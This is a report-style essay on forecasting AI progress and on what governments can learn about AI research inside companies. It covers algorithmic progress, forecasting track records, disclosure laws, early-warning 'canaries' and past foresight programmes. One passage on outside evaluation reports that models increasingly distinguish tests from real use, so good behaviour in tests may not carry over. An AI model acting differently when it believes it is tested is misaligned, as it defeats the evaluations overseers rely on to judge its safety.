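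These factors multiply to about 3,360. The two changes that depended on scale account for 88 percent of that, and the switch to the transformer alone for 72 percent, measured in logarithms because the savings multiply. If these figures are right, progress in algorithms came largely from one or two changes whose value kept rising as companies bought more chips.

The factor of 352 is an extrapolation, though. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and a small error in the slope would grow when extrapolated that far. They also left a factor of 6.5 unexplained and did not test improvements in training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that did, by combining publicly known methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. It found that better data had saved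 a factor of 12.0 and better models only 3.7.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The podcast's experiment began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found had already happened. The experiment also used little compute, so improvements that depend on scale would hardly show.

This dependence on scale makes it harder to spot the next transformer early. Someone who tried the transformer on a small computer in 2017 would have seen a useful improvement, but far less than a factor of 352. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Only organisations with enormous budgets could then discover their value.

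### AlexNet

Each year from 2010, programs in a contest based on ImageNet sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's top five guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, so continuing the trend would have given about 23 percent in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, reached 15.3 percent that year with a deep network they trained on two gaming graphics cards. The next best team got 26.2 percent. Within a few years, most of the field had switched to deep networks.

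A strong clue had been in print for two and a half years. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained an ordinary network with "good old" backpropagation on a graphics card. It misread 35 of 10,000 handwritten digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method. Four fewer errors is a trivial gain, but the method was informative because it used no new algorithm, only a bigger network, many artificially distorted digits and a chip that trained the network 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. The best version took 114.5 hours to train instead of about six months.

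Cireşan and colleagues concluded that better hardware might matter more than better algorithms, and that the approach was very promising for other visual problems. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported that a group of such networks had again beaten every published method.

A careful reader in 2010 could have inferred that slow training had been holding deep networks back, and that graphics chips would keep getting faster. But the digits were small grey images of only ten kinds, and success on them did not guarantee success on photographs of a thousand kinds of object. The evidence supported at most a conditional forecast of the type Popper allowed: if somebody trains a large network on ImageNet with graphics chips, it may win by a wide margin. The reader would still have had to notice one paper among many on digit recognition,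 a problem most of the field considered nearly solved.

### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best public reasoning model, on mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed. Many people had also expected a wider gap between American and Chinese AI because of American restrictions on chip exports.

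DeepSeek had published R1's main training method in February 2024, in a paper called *DeepSeekMath*. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and scores each one. It then compares each score with the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. GRPO saved memory and money because it didn't need the second large model that earlier methods usually used to estimate the first model's expected score.

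If every answer in a group is wrong, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce at least one correct answer in only 1.6 percent of groups of 16, compared with 97 percent for a model that succeeds one time in five. A capable starting model was therefore a precursor too. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) similarly argues that this kind of training began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start.

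In February 2024, even a careful reader had little reason to expect R1. *DeepSeekMath* reported that the training made a small model more consistent but did not seem to add fundamental abilities. Other approaches looked just as promising, including search techniques from game-playing programs, which DeepSeek later reported trying without success.

By the end of December the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI had shown in September that o1 improved with more of this general kind of training and with more computing time per answer. DeepSeek had previewed its own reasoning model in November, and a month later it released V3, a powerful base model, and reported its low training cost. Someone who combined these facts could have expected a strong, cheap Chinese reasoning model within months. Those shocked in January were largely people who had not read or valued open work, much as the Soviet authorities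 had not valued Ufimtsev's theory.

GRPO was probably replaceable, since OpenAI had built o1 first and other researchers later got similar results with different algorithms. A regulator who picked out the GRPO paper in early 2024 would have been watching one of the less essential parts of the research.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasts about AI are easier to score when they concern a published test. The MATH test contains 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021 the best model solved about 7 percent of them, and the test's creators doubted that larger models alone would be a practical way to reach high scores. That August, forecasters competing for prize money expected a best score of about 13 percent by the following June. Google's Minerva reached 50 percent. It was a large language model trained further on mathematical text, and it wrote out its reasoning and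 chose the most common answer from many attempts.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 people, some experts and others "superforecasters" with strong records on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with what happened. The figures are the probabilities the forecasters gave to results that AI later achieved.

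| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events were not independent, because better language models helped with all of them. The forecasters' errors were therefore closer to one large mistake than to four, and one unlikely event proves little about a forecaster. If the events had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

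The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

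More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic and nearly everyone else too cautious. However, most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

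The best-known early success was a much narrower forecast, about chess. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended a graph of chess programs' ratings since 1965 and predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997, which one did. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Forecasting AI Progress* that most other forecasts did worse because they were about general intelligence, which has no such rating.

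### Smooth trends and unexpected abilities

Compute has grown more steadily than almost anything else in AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth for the largest training runs at about 5 times a year. Companies plan chips and data centres years ahead, and a model's average error in predicting text falls fairly regularly as compute rises. Neither trend shows what a model will be able to do as its predictions improve.

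Part of the reason is that steady improvement on each step of a task looks like a sudden new ability to anyone who sees only finished tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will finish about 1 percent of the tasks. At 95 percent per step it finishes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. Todd made a related mistake with test scores, failing to appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent.

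New methods can also substantially change an existing model. Training on human preferences made language models much more useful without making their original training more efficient, and training on checkable answers led to R1. Neither development would have appeared on a graph of compute up to 2023, so someone could have forecast the compute used in 2025 quite well and still been surprised by the Olympiad result.

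Even the trends can mislead, because they depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern transformers, each with more compute than the last, would appear to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with the older LSTM, but would show no gain when compared with a standard transformer. Extending the first trend would predict rapid progress in algorithms even if researchers had no new ideas.

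### Forecasts for 2027 and 2040

Informed people now disagree widely about what comes next. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

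The forecasters' largest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure the forecasters use. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and the same calculation puts AI's contribution at roughly 1.2 to 2.4 times.

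Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's own model had given this result, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, less than a 4 percent chance. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the project's forecasts had hardly changed. The November update also extends several simpler trends, most of which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker support for those dates than it looks, because several of the methods depend on the same estimate or on Anthropic's own reports about its work.

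In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss the difference between their forecasts. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo's date is 13 years earlier, partly because it is for automating AI research, which a company could do long before machines do every job. Their views are more comparable on whether AI will set off a rapid cycle of self-improvement within about three years. Erdil puts the probability at 10 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

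The main disagreement is whether better AI researchers could keep making fast progress with a fixed supply of chips and data. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two simple models. In the usual one, capability is the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by training compute, T. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 lifts it to 10,000. In the other model, capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. Raising A to 1,000 then leaves capability at 100 until the company gets more chips.

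The transformer's advantage grew with compute, which is some evidence for the second model and so for Erdil's caution. But researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have found algorithms that used it better. Much of the progress in data also came from trial and error, which AI could speed up. The most useful evidence would be how quickly research advances inside the companies for a given amount of compute, but METR's estimate covers only one of them.

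## What can governments see of AI research inside companies?

How soon AI automates its own development depends largely on work inside a few companies, and some of that work uses models that nobody else can try. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, before or without public release. Staff can use such a model for months before outsiders learn that it exists. If the model speeds up AI research, the company can also develop the next one sooner, even if it never puts this one in a product.

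### Results from unreleased models

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, including solutions to many of the selected Erdős problems. They came from the unreleased model that had produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt, and an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

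The papers cover 372 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9 percent of those it attempted. By 1 August OpenAI had already published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which came from an internal version of its next model, Astra. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it had solved ten problems out of ten, which would be far more impressive, or ten out of a thousand.

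Publication allowed mathematicians to check the October results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). But outsiders could not give the model their own problems or find out whether it was equally good at chemistry or hacking. A week earlier, a group of mathematicians that advises AI companies had asked the companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The group warned that there could otherwise be a "two-tier system" in which the companies outpace everyone else.

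Another result that week also came from an internal Anthropic model. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse* (Williams, 2026) describes faster algorithms for two standard problems: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Many computer science proofs assumed that no algorithm could improve on the textbook methods in this way. The exponent in the first problem's running time falls from 2 to 1.9992. For a million numbers, this saves about 1 percent in theory, which is useless in practice but enough to refute the assumption.

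Anthropic's model produced the proof, and Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Josh Alman simplified and strengthened it. Williams then tested whether the internal model had been necessary. She gave two released Claude models two older papers and notes that she and a student had left unpublished since 2023. Both models reached the key algorithm in roughly an hour. Without the notes, neither got past the first step in three attempts. Williams already knew which papers would help, so this was easier than finding the proof from scratch. Still, the gap between the internal and released models may have been small in this case, and no literature search could have found one of the precursors, the unpublished notes.

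Google handled Gemini 4 Carbon differently, announcing it on 28 October but at first giving access only to selected cybersecurity defenders while it collected feedback and improved the safeguards. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Carbon still went straight to first place on an independent index. Google opened it to everyone on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). For those 13 days, most people could not use the best-scoring model, but governments knew that it existed and roughly how good it was.

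The delay for Astra was longer. OpenAI released it in the week of 8 September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), at least five weeks after publishing results from the internal version. The company had been using the model for some time before it announced anything, so the full delay was longer still. In a 2025 post that Willison reproduced, an OpenAI researcher wrote that people at such companies usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else".

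### Fewer published methods

Companies have also become less willing to explain how their models work. Google published the transformer in full in 2017. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. After an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad problems, The Decoder reported critics' complaints that the company had again withheld the design, data and costs.

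A yearly index by researchers at Stanford and other universities scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though changes in the questions and in the list of companies may explain part of the drop. There are also exceptions to the trend, such as DeepSeek, which published R1's training method. But a government that relied on papers would learn much less about the leading American models now than in 2017.

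### Seven signals

Published papers are still the best source on how a method works, but they leave out most failures and whatever a company wants to keep secret. Governments can also infer less from a sudden stop in publication than Flyorov could in 1942, because AI companies have commercial reasons to withhold almost any useful method.

Job advertisements can show where a company plans to expand before it has anything to announce, but they don't show what its research has found. A company that starts hiring virologists may have discovered that its models are dangerously good at virology, or may only want to check whether they are. Hiring will also become a poorer guide to the pace of research as AI does more of the work, because a company could speed up without adding staff.

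Data centres are much harder to hide, since they need land, permits and a grid connection. Their power supply gives a rough limit on the largest training run they could support. Suppose, using round figures, a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip accounts for 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. The site has about 67,000 chips. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the site could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days.

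An observer still could not tell whether the company had used those chips for one large training run, hundreds of experiments or millions of customers' questions. Better algorithms also let a company do more with the same chips. Some important advances need very little computing once a model exists. OpenAI's mathematical results took three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing each, which would hardly have shown up in a data centre's electricity use.

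Benchmarks allow direct comparisons, but only between models that companies submit or release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. It recommends private question sets and tests that change regularly. Even when no questions have leaked, a score can mislead if it combines too many kinds of task. Carbon led the independent index with 59 points, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, but it trailed several rivals on professional tasks. On a test of factual knowledge, it invented answers more often than Google's previous model.

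Outside evaluators can learn far more if a company lets them test a model before release and question the people who use it. What they find depends on how much time and access they get, so an evaluator who finds nothing dangerous in a week might have found something in a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

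The US government has its own testing arrangements, but the public knows little about them. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It did not publish the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later declined to give a nonprofit key documents about it, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

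In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the government's AI testing centre, an independent part of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. That raised concerns about the centre's independence. A few officials may therefore know a lot about unreleased models while the legislators who write the rules know very little.

Incident reports show how models behave outside planned tests. The White House finalised its framework weeks after AI agents broke into companies' systems, and Anthropic disclosed a later hacking incident that CBS News described as the fourth of its kind. But incident counts can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose one company has 20 incidents and detects 80 percent of them, while another has 50 and detects 10 percent. The first would report 16 and the second 5. A regulator needs to know how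 each company searches for incidents before comparing the totals.

Employees can reveal what none of these signals show, including how much a company relies on an unreleased model and whether managers have overruled its safety staff. Two members of Biopreparat revealed similar secrets about Soviet biological weapons. But each employee sees only part of a large company, some have grievances or shares that affect what they say, and those who speak risk their jobs.

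### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, three days after the mathematics release, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press described the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

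The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages to METR and the policies in force at the time. Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to control who shares its secrets, and an evaluator often needs such information to judge a model. Whoever is right, other employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may not notice what is missing. A written agreement on which staff may speak to the evaluator, and about what, would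 reduce the risk for both sides.

### Canaries

Governments cannot follow every capability closely, so they need some way to choose. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose looking for early warning signs, which they named after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. The method has three steps:

1. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, such as AI that can manipulate elections. Each expert answers from experience. Machine-learning researchers, for example, describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and each limit becomes a milestone.
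2. The experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B.
3. They pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that blocks the way to something important. These are the canaries.

Suppose that the event is an AI system that can carry out a whole research project alone, and that experts agree on six milestones.

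| Milestone | What it directly supports | Everything that depends on it, including the event |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting its own mistakes | Large programs, unattended experiments, week-long tasks | 4 |
| Remembering earlier results | Week-long tasks, choosing experiments | 3 |
| Writing large programs | Unattended experiments | 2 |
| Running experiments unattended | The whole project | 1 |
| Completing week-long tasks | The whole project | 1 |
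| Choosing good experiments | The whole project | 1 |

In this map, more abilities depend on correcting mistakes than on any other ability, so a regulator would watch for it first. Remembering earlier results may be a bottleneck, because the map shows no other route to choosing good experiments.

The map can fail if developers find another route. For example, a company might run a thousand copies of a model that never notices its own mistakes and use a separate program to discard every result that fails a check. That system might complete week-long tasks without reaching the canary milestone. Citation networks also fail to show alternative routes.

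Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that performs like an average adult on the mental tasks that matter for economic work. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows between milestones themselves, and they called the result far from definitive. They suggested three milestones as canaries, or early warning signs.

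The first was a way of representing information that allows "variable-binding", which keeps a role separate from whatever fills it. A system with this ability can tell "Ann paid Ben" from "Ben paid Ann". Cremer and Whittlestone expected grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation to depend on it. Language models have since become good at all three, but mainly through larger training runs and training on checkable answers. Perhaps the models learned variable-binding along the way, which would mean the arrows were right. But nobody observed that milestone before the abilities that were supposed to follow it, so it gave no warning.

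The second canary, flexible memory, was supposed to allow AI to keep learning from new information. Most models' weights still stay fixed after training, but developers have largely worked around this by letting models process very long texts and consult stored notes. That has been enough for software tasks that would take a person a day or more. The third canary was the ability to use concepts that are not directly visible in a scene, such as number or intention. Language models routinely do this in text, and it is hard to say when they began.

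This test is harsh, because two people drew the map as an illustration and a large group of experts might have drawn a better one. But it suggests that canaries should be things an observer can check, rather than underlying abilities that experts believe are necessary. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers that are easier to check: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would lead governments to revise plans that assume slow progress.

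Both would also appear first inside a company. Cremer and Whittlestone proposed automatic tracking of new publications about canary abilities, which would miss a milestone that an unreleased model had passed. They also recognise that a canary is useless if the next milestones follow within weeks, and that a good map could speed up progress by showing developers what to work on. They prefer a few false alarms to a missed warning. That is sensible if an alarm only prompts closer attention, but false alarms do more harm if they halt projects.

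### What companies must disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that explicitly cover internal deployment. It applies to developers of models above a compute threshold, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million. The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the act.

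| Disclosure | Who receives it | When | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | The public | Reviewed yearly | Yes, including risks from internal use |
| California: report on a new model | The public | By the time outsiders can use it | No |
| California: summary of risk assessments for internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Yes |
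| California: critical safety incidents | The same office | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Yes |
| EU act: notice that a model passes the threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of passing it or knowing that it will | Yes, if meant for the EU market |
| EU code: safety and security report | The Commission's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market | Not if use stays purely internal |

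California's quarterly summaries are the closest the law comes to showing governments how companies use AI internally, but they cover only catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A company could therefore leave out that an internal model had doubled the speed of its research or gained a new ability in mathematics, unless it connected the change with one of those dangers.

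The public also sees little of what the state receives. SB 53 exempts the summaries and incident reports from California's public records law, although the state must publish anonymised information about incidents each year from 2027. Companies can black out trade secrets in their public documents if they explain why. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

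SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

In the EU, the Commission can receive notice of a new model during training, before any public announcement. The EU's code of practice also asks companies to assess risks during development. But the AI Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble indicates that purely internal use generally does not count as putting a model on the market, unless the model is essential to a service for other people or affects their rights. A company that used a model only to design its successor could probably argue that most of the duties did not apply. Some companies have not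 accepted the whole code, and Meta refused to sign it, but the act still binds any company that sells models in the EU.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have a serious commercial argument against having to publish their discoveries. A training method can take years and a great deal of money to find, but a competitor may be able to copy it from a one-page description. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. If companies had to publish every discovery, they might invest less in research or move it to a country with looser rules.

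Companies also have security reasons to keep research private. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers, and foreign intelligence agencies would want the training methods. Early results can also be wrong, as the three withdrawn manuscripts were, and news about AI can move markets within hours, so a company may reasonably want to check a result before anyone else acts on it.

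Most of these arguments against disclosure apply more strongly to publication than to confidential reports to a regulator, and more to methods than to capabilities. A regulator needs to know that a model exists, what it can do, who uses it and how much it speeds up research, and can learn all of this without being told how the model was trained. California already follows part of this approach by keeping the quarterly summaries out of the public record.

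Confidential reports also carry risks. An office that held the secrets of every leading company would be an obvious target for spies, and its staff might later work for a competitor of those companies. Secrecy also prevents independent scientists from checking the regulator's conclusions, and it can hold back other firms, as the wartime patent orders seem to have done.

Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability, and expect outside estimates of it to be far less reliable than companies' own measurements. But no company wants to be the first to measure automation and share the result, because competitors or regulators might use the figure against it. Requiring all companies to do so would remove that disadvantage, provided that they all measured the same thing. One company might report the share of its code that AI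 writes, and another how much sooner its experiments finish. If AI wrote 90 percent of a company's code but researchers still spent most of their time waiting for chips, experiments might finish hardly any sooner.

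## What has government foresight achieved for new technologies?

Regulators who receive good information from companies or journals still have to judge what it means and decide what to do. Since the 1970s, governments have set up foresight units to help. These units have produced hundreds of reports and lists but little evidence of how often they were right. In the two clearest recent cases of early action, on quantum computers and mirror-image bacteria, the work was started by specialists rather than foresight units, and each group understood one specific threat.

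### From a scan to a decision

Most foresight units follow a similar process. Staff scan papers, patents, news and funding records for signs of change, then discard errors and well-known topics. Experts judge which remaining items matter. CSET's *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* describes one common technique, the Delphi method, which uses repeated surveys and group discussions to move experts towards a consensus. The unit then reports to officials, who may change a budget, commission research, draft a rule or do nothing. Maillart and colleagues propose much the same process for their concept-network forecasts.

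A correct warning is wasted if it arrives after lawmakers have voted or never reaches anyone with the power to act. Evaluators therefore have to check both whether a foresight unit picked the right developments and whether its work changed anyone's decisions.

### Advice on request

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely because members were tired of relying on the executive branch's experts to judge that branch's projects. OTA was meant to give early indications of a technology's probable benefits and harms. It mostly answered questions from Congress. A study could begin only at the request of a committee chair, OTA's board or its director. The board had six voting members from each party. Staff and outside contractors then set out the policy options without recommending one.

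OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, on a budget that peaked at $21.3 million in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records two decades of debate over their value. Many members of Congress found the reports balanced and authoritative. The most frequent complaint was that they were slow. Some took 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said they too often came well after Congress had made its decision. Republicans also accused the office of a liberal bias, and others thought it duplicated other agencies' work. Congress cut off its funding in 1995, though Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee behind the cut, still said that OTA had "done a good job".

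No study seems to have scored OTA's reports against later events. Many would be hard to score because they compared options rather than giving dated predictions. There is only slightly more evidence about the reports' effect on policy. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* says only that a report "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact. Supporters credited one report with saving the government enough money to fund the office for a century, but nobody can know how Congress would have voted without that report.

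Congress later asked its auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to take on some of this work. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. OTA had issued about 30 documents a year, although many were short. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology office and planned to expand its staff of analysts from 49 to 140, which suggests that Congress still wanted the advice.

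### Searching for emerging fields by computer

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, tried to automate the scanning through a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), which ran from 2011 to 2017. Its main hypothesis, according to IARPA's *FUSE*, was that emerging technologies leave traces in public papers and patents. For example, IARPA's director said in AFCEA's *Decoding the Future for National Security* that scientists often cite a small group of publications more and more before a major breakthrough. *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, describes one of the programme's systems, which could scan millions of documents in English and Chinese. Such a system could have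 picked up Ufimtsev's theory of radar waves, but not the encryption work that GCHQ kept secret.

The hardest part was deciding what would count as success. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), one of whom was the programme's founding manager, describe this problem in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*. Teams compared their rankings with experts' opinions and with how often people later used a technical term. Growth rates fluctuated widely when the numbers were small, and the training data included information from after the forecast date. After consulting likely users, the programme set a minimum standard. At least a third of the terms on a system's list had to become prominent, and the list had to include at least half of all the terms that did.

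Suppose that 100 terms will become prominent and a system lists 150. It just meets the standard if 50 of its picks are right, which leaves 100 false alarms and 50 misses. Weather forecasters combine these figures in the critical success index:

CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 50 / (50 + 100 + 50) = 25%

According to Klavans and colleagues, three-day forecasts of extreme weather usually score somewhat lower than this.

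They then tested their own method on about 100,000 research communities, which are clusters of papers linked by citations. They used it to predict which communities would increase their share of the world's publications by more than 8 percent a year over the next three years. The method reached 25 percent in six of nine broad fields, but only when they left out communities with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year. With those included, it fell short in every year they tested. Leaving them out is defensible, because a community can qualify by growing from five papers to seven. However, new fields start small, so the method works best once a field has begun to grow.

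The 25 percent standard is also less demanding than it sounds. In 2013, 5,397 of the larger communities had just reached their highest share of publications so far, and 967 of them went on to grow exceptionally. Only 210 other large communities grew exceptionally. A rule that picked every community at its peak would have scored 17 percent, which is 967 correct picks out of 5,607 communities either picked or missed. Much of the more elaborate method's success probably comes from the same tendency of growing fields to keep growing.

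FUSE led to further research, including an IARPA forecasting tournament for scientists and engineers. No public evaluation seems to show whether FUSE ever warned an intelligence agency of something its analysts would otherwise have missed.

### Weak signals in Europe

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, has published lists of "weak signals", or early signs of new technologies, since 2019. Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues (2022), in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021*, explain how they produced one:

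1. Software extracted 7,884,935 concepts from about 11 million recent papers.
2. It found every paper since 1996 that mentioned each concept and calculated the concept's "activeness", the share of those papers that were recent. If 80 of 100 papers on a topic appeared in the last three years, its activeness for that period is 80 percent.
3. Staff and software removed spelling mistakes, conference names, concepts with fewer than five papers and groups of papers that had little in common.
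4. Staff rebuilt the search for each promising concept, partly to catch old technologies with new names. Experts from the European Medicines Agency advised on the medical ones.

This left 93 signals, including concrete for use on Mars and batteries made with calcium. Eulaerts and colleagues warn that the list is incomplete and that some signals may never lead to a technology.

Some of the signals were not early. American regulators had approved one of the drugs on the list, inebilizumab, in 2020, and Britain had authorised another, the COVID-19 treatment molnupiravir, in 2021. The list also includes health chatbots and "green AI" but has no entry for large language models, although it came out in the same year as ChatGPT. The omission may not be an error, since the filters are meant to remove topics that are already well known. But a reader relying on the list would not have learned about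 the technology that took up much of European regulators' time over the next few years.

The latest edition, *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025), adds patents and describes 221 signals from 2024. The JRC has also used its weak signals in reports on border control and nuclear safety, and other foresight work at the Commission has drawn on them. It is less clear whether they have changed any decisions. *Technologies at a very early stage of development* (Joanny, Giraldi and colleagues, 2020) makes recommendations based on the first list of 256 signals and finds Europe vulnerable in 179 of them, which is too many for a minister to act on at once.

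### Scoring old lists

The 2019 list is now old enough to check. But in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) surveyed public sources in September 2026 and found no commercial provider or public programme that had published an assessment of its own past lists. Gracia's company sells such lists and so has a commercial interest in this finding, but a single counterexample would refute it.

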